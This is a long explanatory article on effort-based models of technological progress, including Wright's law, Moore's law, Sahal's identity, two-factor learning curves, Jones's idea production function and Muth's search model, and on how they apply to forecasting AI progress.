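# Models of technological progress based on effort, and their use in forecasting AI

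## Effort-based models of progress and the case for them in AI forecasting

In effort-based models of technological progress, how advanced a technology is, or how fast it improves, depends on how much effort people have put into it and not only on the date. Modellers measure that effort in units manufactured, research spending, researchers employed or computing power used. The best-known effort-based model came out of American aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, and engineers and economists have since fitted it to chemicals, solar panels, semiconductors and dozens of other products. The main alternative is the time trend, which projects past improvement forward using only the date. Applying effort-based models to artificial intelligence is a more recent idea. Miles Brundage (2015) argued for it in *Modeling Progress in AI*, when he could find little formal analysis of how fast the field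 was moving, or why.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. A score of 70% describes one system at one time, and isn't enough to predict next year's score. With several dated scores, forecasters can draw a line through them and extend it. This time trend usually follows the general form of Moore's law, named after an observation about computer chips, in which cost falls or performance rises by a constant percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that adopting this law means treating progress as inexorable, dependent on time rather than on anything controllable such as research and development. Effort-based models use a count of work instead of the date, though some use both.

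### Wright's aircraft

In 1936, Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published a study of "the effect of quantity production on cost". His charts, as Mishina describes them in *Learning by New Experiences*, plotted the cost of an aircraft, or one component of that cost, against the aircraft's place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and the curve looked straight on logarithmic scales. After years of gathering data, Wright had fewer than 150 aircraft to go on in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

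Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve, and that only one of his three explanations clearly involves an organisation learning. The others fit equally well with economies of scale, the savings from running a larger operation. Wright's list, which Mishina quotes, includes workers becoming more proficient, but it also includes spreading the time spent setting up machines over more aircraft in a longer run, a saving that would occur even if nobody learned anything.

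Mishina even suspects that Wright was indifferent between counting all aircraft to date and counting aircraft per month. Each one took so long to build that a monthly rate would have meant counting fractions of an aircraft. Accounts also differ on what stood on the other axis. Mishina writes of the labour that each unit required, whereas *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US military thesis, has Wright's hypothesis concern the average labour cost of all aircraft up to a given point. (For long production runs this matters little. If the average follows Wright's law, the cost of the latest unit very nearly does too, with the same slope.)

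Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as "a proxy for the level of effort invested". On this reading, an industry learns more as it produces more, and the knowledge accumulates without loss. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, give two separate justifications for using cumulative production. The first is that firms gain experience by making things, which leads to improvements. The second is that cumulative production indicates how much profit a technology can bring, and the prospect of profit draws effort towards improving it. If the second is right, firms need not learn anything from production, because the improvement comes from engineers whose salaries a large market can support.

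Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, an article for business managers, took a view broad enough to cover both. He saw the curve as describing the collective efforts of many people, including tool engineers and staff employed solely to look for improvements. His reading is the easiest of these to apply to AI, where research is a more obvious source of improvement than repetition.

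### The curve in numbers

On an ordinary scale equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 10 aircraft to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Moore's law gives a straight line when the cost axis is logarithmic and the other axis shows plain dates. Wright's law needs logarithmic scales on both axes, because under it cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Mathematicians call such a relation a power law:

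C = a × Q^ω

Here C is the cost of a unit, Q is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and ω (omega) is the Wright exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the form from which Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, begin:

log C = log a + ω log Q

This is a straight line with slope ω. The exponent ω is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%, and it is negative when cost falls. The percentage fall in cost per doubling, 1 − 2^ω, is the learning rate.

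Hirschmann's example is the "80% curve" of aircraft assembly, in which each doubling of the number of planes built cuts the direct labour per plane by 20%. The fourth plane took 80% as much labour as the second, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. This is a learning rate of 20% and an exponent of about −0.32. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, gives the same learning rate for solar panels, whose cost falls 20% with each doubling of the number installed.

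Learning rates differ in other cases. Mishina's simplest fit for the B-17 heavy bombers that Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War has an exponent of −0.472, which means that direct labour hours per airframe fell by 27.9% with each doubling. Hirschmann estimates that an operation consisting of three-quarters machine work has a learning rate of only about 10% (a 90% curve).

If each doubling of cumulative production brings the same gain, each additional unit adds less than the one before. The second aircraft off the line doubles the total, but after the thousandth, the next doubling takes another thousand. The gain per year therefore depends on how fast cumulative production grows.

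Cumulative production is a stock, everything made up to a given date, while annual production is a flow, the amount added in a year. Research effort can likewise be measured as the total years of work put into a field or as the number of researchers working in it now. It matters which measure a model uses, because the flow can fall while the stock keeps rising. Ford began building an armoured car, the M-20, in May 1943. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) shows that output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed per vehicle kept falling almost continuously. Plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, labour per vehicle lies close to a straight line, which favours using the stock.

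A plain experience curve (another name for Wright's curve) fits the B-17 less well. Labour per airframe reached its low of 15,316 hours in August 1944, then rose to 21,357 by December as Boeing cut back production. The curve can't account for that rise, because it predicts that labour falls as cumulative production grows, and cumulative production can only go up.

Anyone who forecasts with such a model has to supply the future effort first. The result is a conditional forecast of what cost will be if cumulative production reaches a given level. In Lafond, Bailey and their co-authors' version, the forecaster takes the logarithm of today's cost and adds ω times the expected increase in the logarithm of cumulative production. Moore's law, by contrast, gives a cost for a date. Because one forecast depends on production and the other on time, it is awkward to say which law forecasts better.

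### Brundage's case for a dynamic model

Brundage complained in 2015 that AI evaluations were static. The field had plenty of tests, from narrow vision benchmarks to proposals for moving beyond the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation). Researchers could use them to see where a particular system or capability stood, but not how the field had got there or how progress might continue. He argued that principled extrapolation would require a dynamic model that included "time or some measure of effort", which other fields already had. He cited the comparison by Nagy and colleagues as an example of such work.

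Because of the "or" in that phrase, a plain time trend would meet the requirement as Brundage stated it, and he accepted that a simple exponential often captures progress in other technologies surprisingly well. But he also wanted to explain progress causally and to make some hidden assumptions explicit. People who disagreed about an intelligence explosion (a runaway increase in AI capability) or about mass unemployment were each relying on some implicit model of AI progress, but they rarely gave enough detail for others to check it.

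He had some evidence that models help. In the forecasting literature he reviewed, quantitative forecasts of technology had generally done better than qualitative ones, and within AI, predictions from models had generally done better than predictions from intuition. Short-term forecasts had also done better than long-term ones, which is less encouraging for forecasting AI decades ahead. These findings support using a model rather than intuition, but they don't by themselves show that the model should be based on effort over time.

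The drivers he had in mind were computer hardware and human research effort. Hardware was to be an explicit independent variable, an input with its own uncertain future, and Brundage described four links between it and software:

- Faster chips let researchers train larger neural networks on more data in a reasonable time, so a given algorithm reaches a higher level of performance.
- Better software lets them spread the work over many machines and so use more hardware at once.
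- An improvement in either one lets a system do the same task faster.
- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The last link makes progress harder to capture in a simple equation, because hardware then improves AI both directly and through research. A modeller who treats the two drivers as separate will misattribute some of the gain. Brundage could cite only one source on their relative size, Katja Grace's analysis of several domains, which found that better algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much to performance as better hardware had.

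Brundage suggested measuring research effort in quality-adjusted research years, which count the quality of the work as well as its quantity, or by funding, which modellers of clean energy had already used. Researchers could then compare these measures with the historical rate of progress in AI. He also counts some human work against progress. If a system needs a graduate student to adapt it to each new problem, Brundage counts that as less progress than the same performance without the help. Adding the hours spent tuning a system to the hours spent inventing better algorithms would therefore combine work that makes a result count for less with work that causes progress.

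*Modeling Progress in AI* lists the parts that a model should have but contains no fitted equation, no data series on research effort and no forecast. Brundage called his treatment of hardware and software qualitative and left the model's structure and parameters to later empirical work. His argument for building the model relied on the record of such models elsewhere.

### When effort stops growing

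Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production has doubled every year. Cost has then fallen 20% a year, so a time trend fits this history as well as Wright's law, which is based on effort rather than time. Their forecasts will also agree as long as cumulative production keeps doubling every year.

Lafond, Bailey and their co-authors note that if the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant amount r each year, the logarithm of cost changes by μ = ωr each year, and Wright's law becomes equivalent to Moore's law. Here, in natural logarithms, r is 0.693, ω is −0.322 and μ is −0.223, so cost falls by 20% a year.

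Now suppose annual production is frozen, so the factories turn out as much each year as they did in the year before the freeze. The stock doubled in that year, so if it stands at 100 units at the freeze, 50 of them date from that year, and every later year adds another 50.

| Years after the freeze | Cumulative production | Cost under the time trend | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
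| 1 | 150 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 80% |
| 5 | 350 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 600 | 11% | 56% |

After ten years of 20% declines, the time trend puts cost at 0.8 to the power 10, or 11%, of its starting level. The stock has grown only sixfold by then, which is about 2.6 doublings, so Wright's law puts cost at 0.8 to the power 2.6, or 56%. Reaching 11% under Wright's law takes ten full doublings, or a stock of 102,400 units, and factories that add 50 a year would need 2,046 years to get there. Cost keeps falling in this example, but the fall becomes very slow.

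The reverse happens when effort speeds up. Nagy and colleagues consider solar panels, whose production was doubling roughly every three years when they wrote. If that growth suddenly quickened, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Until the growth rate of effort changes, it is hard to distinguish the two kinds of model using data. The records Nagy and colleagues had for 62 technologies contained too few such changes to show which kind is right, and in their tests Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's.

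### Why not just use the trend?

A serious argument for using a time trend is that it is simpler, requiring only costs and dates. Wright's law also requires a record of past production and a forecast of future production, and any error in that forecast carries over into the cost forecast. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge this extra step, and they used Moore's law when illustrating their method with a forecast for solar electricity. Lafond, Bailey and their co-authors judge Moore's law more convenient, and just as good, for a business-as-usual forecast.

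If effort drives progress, a "business as usual" forecast that extends a trend from years when effort was doubling implicitly assumes that effort will keep doubling. In the invented example, that assumption implies 102,400 units after ten years, whereas the factories make a total of 600. Switching to Wright's law does not remove the uncertainty about future production, but it makes the assumption explicit, so other people can dispute it and the forecaster can try several production paths.

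This reply holds only to the extent that effort drives progress. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience, as measured by patents, was not growing exponentially. In such fields, the trend may not depend on a hidden assumption about effort. Lafond and colleagues attach the same condition to the main attraction of Wright's law, which is its use in policy. If experience causes the fall in cost, a government can use Wright's law to estimate how far the cost of a technology would fall if it paid for twice as much production. Moore's law cannot be used this way because it does not include production.

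## Choosing the equation that links effort to progress

Modellers have proposed other equations for falling costs besides Moore's law and Wright's law. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, also covers Goddard's law, which uses annual production instead of cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues compared six such equations, and economists who study energy and growth have written others that include research as an input. Equations that fit past data equally well can give very different forecasts, so a modeller has to choose partly by what each one implies about the cause of progress.

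### Six equations for cost

As before, C is the cost of a unit and Q is cumulative production, here counted to the end of the year. The date in years is t, and the production of a single year is q. The other letters are constants that the modeller fits to data. Moore's law in logarithms is

log C = log a + μt

where μ is again the yearly change in the logarithm of cost. Wright's law has cumulative production in place of the date:

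log C = log a + ω log Q

The production record has to go back to the first unit, or the modeller has to guess what came before it starts. A variant leaves out the current year:

log C = log a + ω log (Q − q)

Q − q is everything made before the year began. The lag makes sense if people need time to turn experience into savings. It also makes forecasting easier, because a forecast of next year's cost then uses production only up to the end of this year, and production has to be forecast only for costs in later years.

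Goddard's law drops cumulative production altogether:

log C = log a + s log q

Goddard (1982), in *Debunking the Learning Curve*, argued that every well-behaved learning curve has a matching curve of unit cost against annual production, which he called the opportunity curve, and that this second curve is the causal one. Growing demand gives a manufacturer much more opportunity and money to mechanise and to build plant for larger batches. Nagy and colleagues read this as a claim that economies of scale are the only driver of cost. The constant s, which relates cost to annual production, is negative, so cost falls when production rises and rises again when production drops.

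That last property is hard to reconcile with Goddard's own account, because a firm that has bought better machines still owns them after a bad year. The wartime evidence is mixed. Labour per B-17 rose when Boeing cut production, as Goddard's law predicts, but labour per M-20 armoured car kept falling long after output peaked.

The remaining two equations have two variables each. One combines annual production with everything made earlier:

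log C = log a + s log q + ω log (Q − q)

Nagy and colleagues attribute it to Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), whose paper *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. They had detailed records of costs and of research and development (R&D), and they could ask the company's staff what had happened. The chemicals whose cost tracked production experience most closely had been through specific initiatives, mostly R&D on the production process. Experience had generally neither prompted nor informed that R&D. Cumulative output mattered because it was related to how much the company expected to sell in future, and expected sales determined which R&D projects looked worth paying for.

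If that is right in general, the equation should use expected future production as its input, and cumulative production works only while it predicts future production well. Cumulative production would stop working for a product with a long history and a shrinking market. However, the study covers a single company, and aircraft assembly may well differ from chemicals.

The last of the six combines cumulative production with the date:

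log C = log a − ht + ω log Q

This equation comes from Nordhaus (2009), *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. The constant h is the yearly rate at which cost would fall without any learning from production. Nordhaus calls this exogenous technological change, a term that covers ideas from other industries, fundamental inventions, economies of scale, and even the returns to R&D. As the title suggests, he wrote the equation down mainly to warn people about learning curves, not to offer a better way to forecast.

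The invented factories from earlier show how much the six equations can differ. After years of doubling their stock and cutting cost by 20% a year, the factories froze annual production. All six equations fit the years before the freeze perfectly.

| Equation | What the forecaster must know about the future | Cost ten years after the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | The date | 11% |
| Wright | Cumulative production | 56% |
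| Wright with a one-year lag | Cumulative production up to the year before | 46% |
| Goddard | Annual production | 100% |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Annual and cumulative production | 46% to 100% |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | 11% to 56% |

Under Goddard's law, cost stops falling at once because annual production has stopped growing. The lagged version of Wright's law still gives a full 20% fall in the first year because the last doubling has not yet taken effect. The two-variable equations give ranges because any split of the past fall in cost between the two variables fits the historical data, as long as neither variable raises cost.

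### Sahal's identity

The reason six different equations can share one history is a piece of algebra that Lafond and colleagues trace to Sahal, who published it in 1979. Suppose cost changes at a constant rate μ, as in Moore's law, and cumulative production grows at a constant rate g:

C = C₀ × e^(μt)

Q = Q₀ × e^(gt)

C₀ and Q₀ are the values at the start, and e is the base of natural logarithms. From the second line, t = log(Q/Q₀)/g. Putting this in place of t in the first line gives

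C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(μ/g)

This is Wright's law with ω = μ/g. The previous section derived Moore's law from Wright's, while here a steady fall in cost and steady growth in production together imply a perfect experience curve.

If a product's cost falls 10% a year and its cumulative production doubles every three years, then μ is −0.105, g is 0.231 and ω is −0.46, which gives a learning rate of 27%. Compounding gives the same answer more simply, because over the three years production takes to double, cost falls to 0.9³, or 73%, of its starting level.

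The derivation does not assume that production lowers cost. If inventions in an unrelated industry made cost fall exponentially while sales grew exponentially, the points would still lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that experience causes the fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data, and that the Wright exponents they measured directly were close to those they calculated as μ/g.

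The same thing happens with annual production. If q grows at a constant rate, Q grows at that rate too, so their ratio stays fixed and Goddard's exponent equals Wright's. In Nordhaus's equation the total rate of change is μ = −h + ωg, which is one equation with two unknowns, h and ω. For the invented factories, h could be zero with a learning rate of 20%, or 0.1 with a learning rate of about 12%, and more years of steady doubling would not show which is correct.

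The identity also holds for other measures of effort. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee and colleagues (2016) analysed performance and patents in 28 fields of technology, as well as production and revenue for integrated circuits. They confirmed Sahal's equation for patents and revenue, and found it quite accurate where exponential curves fitted both performance and effort well and a power law fitted the relationship between them well.

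Learning rates based on different kinds of effort therefore can't be compared without allowing for how fast each kind was growing. If patents for the product above double every six years while production doubles every three, the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of 47% per doubling of patents and 27% per doubling of production, and both figures are correct.

### Adding research to the experience curve

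None of the six equations has research in it explicitly. For a government that wants cheaper wind power this is a serious gap, because it can pay for turbines or for laboratories, and an ordinary experience curve gives it a reason to pay only for turbines. In 2000 Kouvaritakis and colleagues proposed the two-factor learning curve to fill the gap. In the notation used here it is

C = a × Q^ω × K^ρ

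where Q is now cumulative installed capacity, K is a stock of knowledge from past research and ρ (rho) is the percentage change in cost for a 1% rise in that stock, again negative when cost falls. Miketa and Schrattenholzer (2004), in *Experiments with a methodology to model the role of R&D expenditures*, call the two effects "learning by doing" and "learning by searching".

The simplest knowledge stock is the sum of all research spending to date. Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, used a more careful one:

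K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + RD(t − x)

Each year, a fraction δ (delta) of the knowledge stock becomes obsolete, and research spending from x years earlier is added to it, because research takes time to produce anything useful. Under Wright's law, experience does not depreciate. With depreciation, a country that stops funding research loses knowledge, and the equation then gives a rising cost unless new capacity makes up for the loss.

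Klaassen and colleagues fitted this equation to the investment costs of wind farms in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom. Each doubling of capacity cut cost by 5.4%, and each doubling of the knowledge stock cut it by 12.6%. If both double, cost falls to 0.946 × 0.874, or 83%, of its earlier level. Someone who fitted a plain experience curve to that history would find a learning rate of 17% and credit all of it to building turbines. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, found that plain curves also overstated the effect of learning by doing in a range of other electricity technologies, especially the newer ones. His estimates for learning by research were generally higher than those for learning by doing.

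The knowledge stock measures spending, which is a rough guide to knowledge. Germany's wind programme of the 1970s tried to build very large turbines using aerospace knowledge, and the literature reviewed by Klaassen and colleagues describes it as a failure. Small turbines based on ordinary engineering and shipbuilding did much better, helped by Danish expertise that German research spending had not paid for. The same literature suggests that Danish research was more effective than German or British research. Yet Klaassen and colleagues' statistical analysis supported using the same learning rates for all three countries.

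Economists call a product of powers like this one a Cobb–Douglas function. In *A two-factor learning model for private sector industrial firms*, Boucher (2021) describes it as the conventional choice in energy studies, most of which concern public R&D on renewables, but he argues for a different form when private firms are deciding between research and capacity. If the two terms are multiplied, doubling research lowers cost by the same percentage however little anyone has built, and research could in principle keep lowering cost forever without any production. This is implausible for a technology that engineers can only debug in the field.

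Jamasb added a second equation in which falling cost increases installed capacity, since people buy more of a technology when it gets cheaper. He thought that including lags and depreciation was correct in principle, but he left them out because he could not set them properly for so many technologies at once. Barreto and Kypreos (2004) included both in *Endogenizing R&D and market experience in the "bottom-up" energy-systems ERIS model*, which builds the two-factor curve into a model that searches for the cheapest energy system.

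### Jones's idea production function

The two-factor curve still starts from production and adds research to it. Growth economists start from research. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. It is an idea production function, an equation giving the rate of technological improvement from current research effort and the level already reached:

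dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. Higher values are better, so for a product A could be the inverse of cost. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time. R is the flow of research effort at a given moment, such as the number of researchers at work. λ (lambda) and β (beta) are constants. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) includes a third constant, θ (theta), which multiplies the right-hand side. θ is omitted here because choosing suitable units for R makes it equal to 1.

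*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI, where A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

The constant λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. With λ = 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, and doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. λ can be below 1 because teams unknowingly duplicate each other's work ("stepping on toes") and because some problems have to be solved one step after another, however many people are available. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis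 (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

The constant β describes how past progress affects the next improvement. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless research effort grows to compensate. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage improvement every year, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. If β is below 0, each improvement makes the next one so much easier that growth speeds up even with constant research. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They report that β is well above 0 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

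"Harder to find" refers to percentage gains in A. If research effort is constant and β = 0.5, the yearly gain in A still increases as A grows, but less than proportionally. With β = 1, the same effort adds the same amount every year, so going from 1 to 2 takes as long as going from 2 to 3. The absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1.

Moore's law is the special case in which λ and β are both 0. Research effort then has no effect, and A grows at a constant rate. Modellers can therefore test whether effort belongs in the equation by checking whether the data rule out λ = 0.

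### Wright's law with research as the effort

Set λ = 1, so that there is no duplication, and suppose β is above 0. Multiplying both sides of Jones's equation by A^(β−1) puts everything involving A on the left:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = R

By the chain rule of calculus, the left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β divided by β. Adding up both sides over time, from a start date to the present, gives

A^β − A₀^β = β × S

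where A₀ is the level at the start date and S is cumulative research since then, for example in researcher-years. If A has grown so much that A₀^β is negligible beside A^β, this becomes

A = (β × S)^(1/β)

so A is proportional to S^(1/β). If cost is the inverse of A, cost is proportional to S^(−1/β), which is Wright's law with cumulative research in place of cumulative production and ω = −1/β.

Doubling A therefore takes 2^β times as much cumulative research, which is twice as much when β = 1 and four times as much when β = 2. The 80% curve of aircraft assembly has an exponent of −0.32, which corresponds to a β of 3.1, so halving the cost takes 8.6 times the cumulative effort. Any falling experience curve corresponds to a β above 0. The same mathematics fits Wright's description, in which each aircraft saves less labour than the one before, and Jones's, in which ideas get harder to find.

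If a field doubles its cumulative research every year and then keeps its number of researchers constant, its progress slows along the same path as the frozen factory's under Wright's law in the earlier table. A laboratory with a constant staff gets steady percentage growth only if β is 0.

Ignoring A₀^β is somewhat questionable. Erdil and colleagues note that the formula is exact only if the technology began at zero and the same equation has held ever since, and they consider such fields scarce. In practice, a modeller can pick a start date at which A^β was far below its present value, but knowing how far below requires β, which the modeller is trying to estimate. The equivalent problem with aircraft is that workers brought experience from earlier models.

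If λ is below 1, the same steps give a stock in which each year's research counts as R^λ rather than R, so effort spread thinly over many years adds more than the same effort in a short burst. A hundred researchers working for one year and ten researchers working for ten years both make 100 researcher-years. With λ = 0.5, the one-year burst adds √100, or 10, to the stock, while the ten-year programme adds 10 × √10, or about 32. Plain cumulative research is the same for both, which matters for AI because much of the effort is recent.

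### The return to research effort

Now suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate g_R and technology at a constant rate g_A. The growth rate of A is R^λ × A^(−β), and for this to stay constant, the growth in R^λ must exactly offset the growth in A^β. The first grows at λ × g_R and the second at β × g_A. Setting them equal gives

g_A / g_R = λ/β

This ratio is the return to research effort. If it is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows 10% a year, the technology improves by about 5% a year. When λ = 1, the ratio is 1/β, which is the Wright exponent with its sign reversed. Cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so the result is Sahal's identity again, with research as the effort.

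It also gives the long-run effect of a permanent change. If research effort is permanently 1% higher than it would have been, R^λ is about λ% higher each year. Research done before the change eventually becomes a tiny part of the stock, so A ends up about λ/β% higher. But the growth rate returns to its earlier value, because it depends on how fast effort grows rather than on its level.

Two fields can have the same return to research effort and still respond differently to a shock. Suppose one field has λ = 1 and β = 2, and another has λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The ratio λ/β is 0.5 in both, so the two fields would look the same under steady growth. If the number of researchers in each suddenly doubles and then grows as before, both technologies end up 41% better than they would have been. But the growth rate immediately doubles in the first field and rises only 1.41 times in the second, so the second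 takes longer to get the full benefit. For a forecast of the next three years, that difference in speed could matter more than the ratio.

Erdil and colleagues recommend Jones's equation only where exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponential growth in A, and they use that principle to decide how to express A. Suppose a benchmark score climbs by the same number of points each year while research effort grows exponentially. The modeller should then take A to be the exponential of the score, because that quantity grows exponentially.

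### How to choose

The purpose of the forecast narrows the field most quickly:

- For a business-as-usual forecast, Moore's law is enough.
- For the effect of buying more of a product, Wright's law is the simplest candidate, subject to the condition about cause given earlier.
- Goddard's law, or its combination with cumulative production, suits questions about the size of plants, or about a market that may shrink.
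- The two-factor curve is for dividing a budget between deployment and research.
- Jones's equation is for a field driven by research, when the number of researchers or their resources may change. Of the equations here it is the only one that separates duplication from ideas getting harder to find.

Nordhaus's equation, which adds a time term to Wright's law, is useful mostly as a check on the learning rate. If adding the term changes the estimated rate a lot, the data do not support a policy forecast based on that rate.

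A modeller may have too little data to fit the equation that best suits the purpose. Moore's law, both versions of Wright's law and Goddard's law have two constants each. The two-variable cost equations have three, as does the two-factor curve, not counting its depreciation rate and time lag. Jones's equation also has three (λ, β and θ), and according to Erdil and colleagues, a modeller needs values of A for at least four dates to determine them, even if the data contain no noise.

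Real data series are noisy and short. Those that Nagy and colleagues collected ran from 10 to 39 years. With so few points, an extra constant tends to fit the noise in past data, which is called overfitting. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's equation from their comparison because it matched the years used for fitting well but made large, erratic errors in the years after. They suspected the same problem in Sinclair and colleagues' equation, which made worse forecasts at long range. Lafond and colleagues note that fitting more than one parameter to series this short often makes forecasts worse, and they fitted only one.

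A long history isn't enough to choose an equation, because of Sahal's identity. A modeller may learn more from ten years that include a boom and a slump than from forty in which production and research both grew at steady rates. Even so, Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research input improves the fit significantly over λ = 0, in which case the history gives no statistical reason to prefer an effort-based equation.

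Someone with outside reasons to believe that research matters can still use Jones's equation with little data by fixing one of its constants. Setting λ to 1 turns the equation into an experience curve, in which progress depends on cumulative research through a single exponent. If effort has grown steadily, the fitted exponent will be close to the true λ/β even if the true λ is below 1, because the fitted β compensates for the error. But the forecast will be wrong if effort starts growing faster or slower. If the true λ is 0.5, a sudden doubling of researchers would raise the growth rate by 41%, whereas the simplified equation predicts that it would double.

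## Why more effort should bring improvement: innovation modelled as search

Wright's law and its relatives describe how much cost falls as effort accumulates, but they don't explain why. Economists and physicists have looked for an explanation in evolution. In their models, people try variations on a product or process, keep those that turn out better and drop the rest. More effort allows more trials, but the better the product already is, the less likely the next trial is to improve it. Modellers can derive a power law from these assumptions, as well as the size and timing of individual improvements, so they can test the models on more than the shape of the curve.

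### Nelson and Winter's firms

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, presents the best-known economic version of the evolutionary view. The firms in its models follow routines, or settled ways of producing, investing and looking for improvements, which play the role of genes. A firm searches near the technique it already uses or copies a competitor, rather than comparing every possible technique, and switches if it finds something better. In the book's most complex model, profitable firms add capital and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink and look for a more efficient technique.

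In such a model, an industry's average cost can fall even when nobody discovers anything, because a firm that already has a cheap technique takes business from its rivals. Nelson and Winter studied this selection together with search, largely by simulation, so their work gives a mechanism for falling costs but no simple formula for how far cost falls with each doubling of effort.

The search can be partly random even when skilled engineers conduct it. In the late 1920s, aircraft designers knew that wheels fixed below the wings or fuselage were becoming a handicap as planes got faster, and they had several ideas for replacing them. They disagreed about which was best, so they tried them, and retractable wheels won. The historian Walter Vincenti calls such trials partly blind. The designers had used their professional knowledge to narrow the options a great deal, but they couldn't tell in advance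 which would win.

### The best of n trials

John Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, models the search without competition between firms. He supposes that people in a factory try out techniques drawn at random from a fixed population. Let the starting cost be 1, and suppose the chance that a trial yields a technique costing less than c is c^γ. The constant γ (gamma) measures how scarce cheap techniques are. One trial in ten yields a technique costing less than 0.1 when γ = 1, but only one in a thousand does when γ = 3.

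The factory keeps the cheapest technique found so far. After n trials its cost is still above c only if all n trials missed, and the chance of that is

(1 − c^γ)^n

This is close to 1 when c^γ is much smaller than 1/n, and close to 0 when c^γ is much larger. The best cost therefore lies near the point where c^γ equals 1/n, which gives

c ≈ n^(−1/γ)

This is Wright's law with trials in place of cumulative production and an exponent of −1/γ. With γ = 3, doubling the number of trials multiplies cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, which is very close to the 80% curve of aircraft assembly. If each aircraft built gives the workforce about one chance to try something, trials grow in proportion to cumulative production, and the model produces Wright's law.

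Muth's theory also fits three facts that a plain power law misses. First, cost often falls more slowly at first than the later curve would suggest. The theory can explain this if some search took place before the first unit was made. If that unit is already as good as the best of 100 trials, the factory's first 100 trials only double the total. Second, cost eventually stops falling, as it must if the set of possible techniques is fixed and one of them is the cheapest. Third, improvement is irregular, because each success is a matter of chance.

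Muth complained that earlier theories either disagreed with the main facts or assumed what they set out to explain. One could say the same of c^γ, since it assumes one power law to derive another. But the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), which extended Muth's model, points out that a wide range of distributions take this form close to zero cost, and only the cheapest techniques matter once the search has gone on for a while. The assumption that techniques exist at costs all the way down to zero is more doubtful, since an aircraft, for example, needs some aluminium however cleverly people build it.

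### How often a trial sets a record

An improvement in this model is a record, a trial that beats every earlier one. If the trials are independent draws from one distribution, the best of the first n is equally likely to be any of them. The n-th trial is therefore the record with probability 1/n, whether cheap techniques are common or scarce. The expected number of records in n trials is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

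which for large n is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. Ten trials produce about 2.9 records on average, a thousand produce 7.5 and a million produce 14.4 (the first trial always counts as one).

The size of the improvements does depend on γ. When a trial succeeds, its cost is on average γ/(γ + 1) of the old best, so with γ = 3 each success cuts cost by about 25% on average, whether it comes early or late. As successes accumulate, cost therefore falls exponentially, but the average wait for the next success grows exponentially. McNerney and colleagues explain the power law as the result of these two opposing effects.

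A factory that searched this way would have a jagged experience curve, with about seven sharp drops in a thousand trials and flat stretches between them. The curves for real products are usually smoother, perhaps because they average over many firms or because a product has many parts that improve at different times.

### Thick and thin tails

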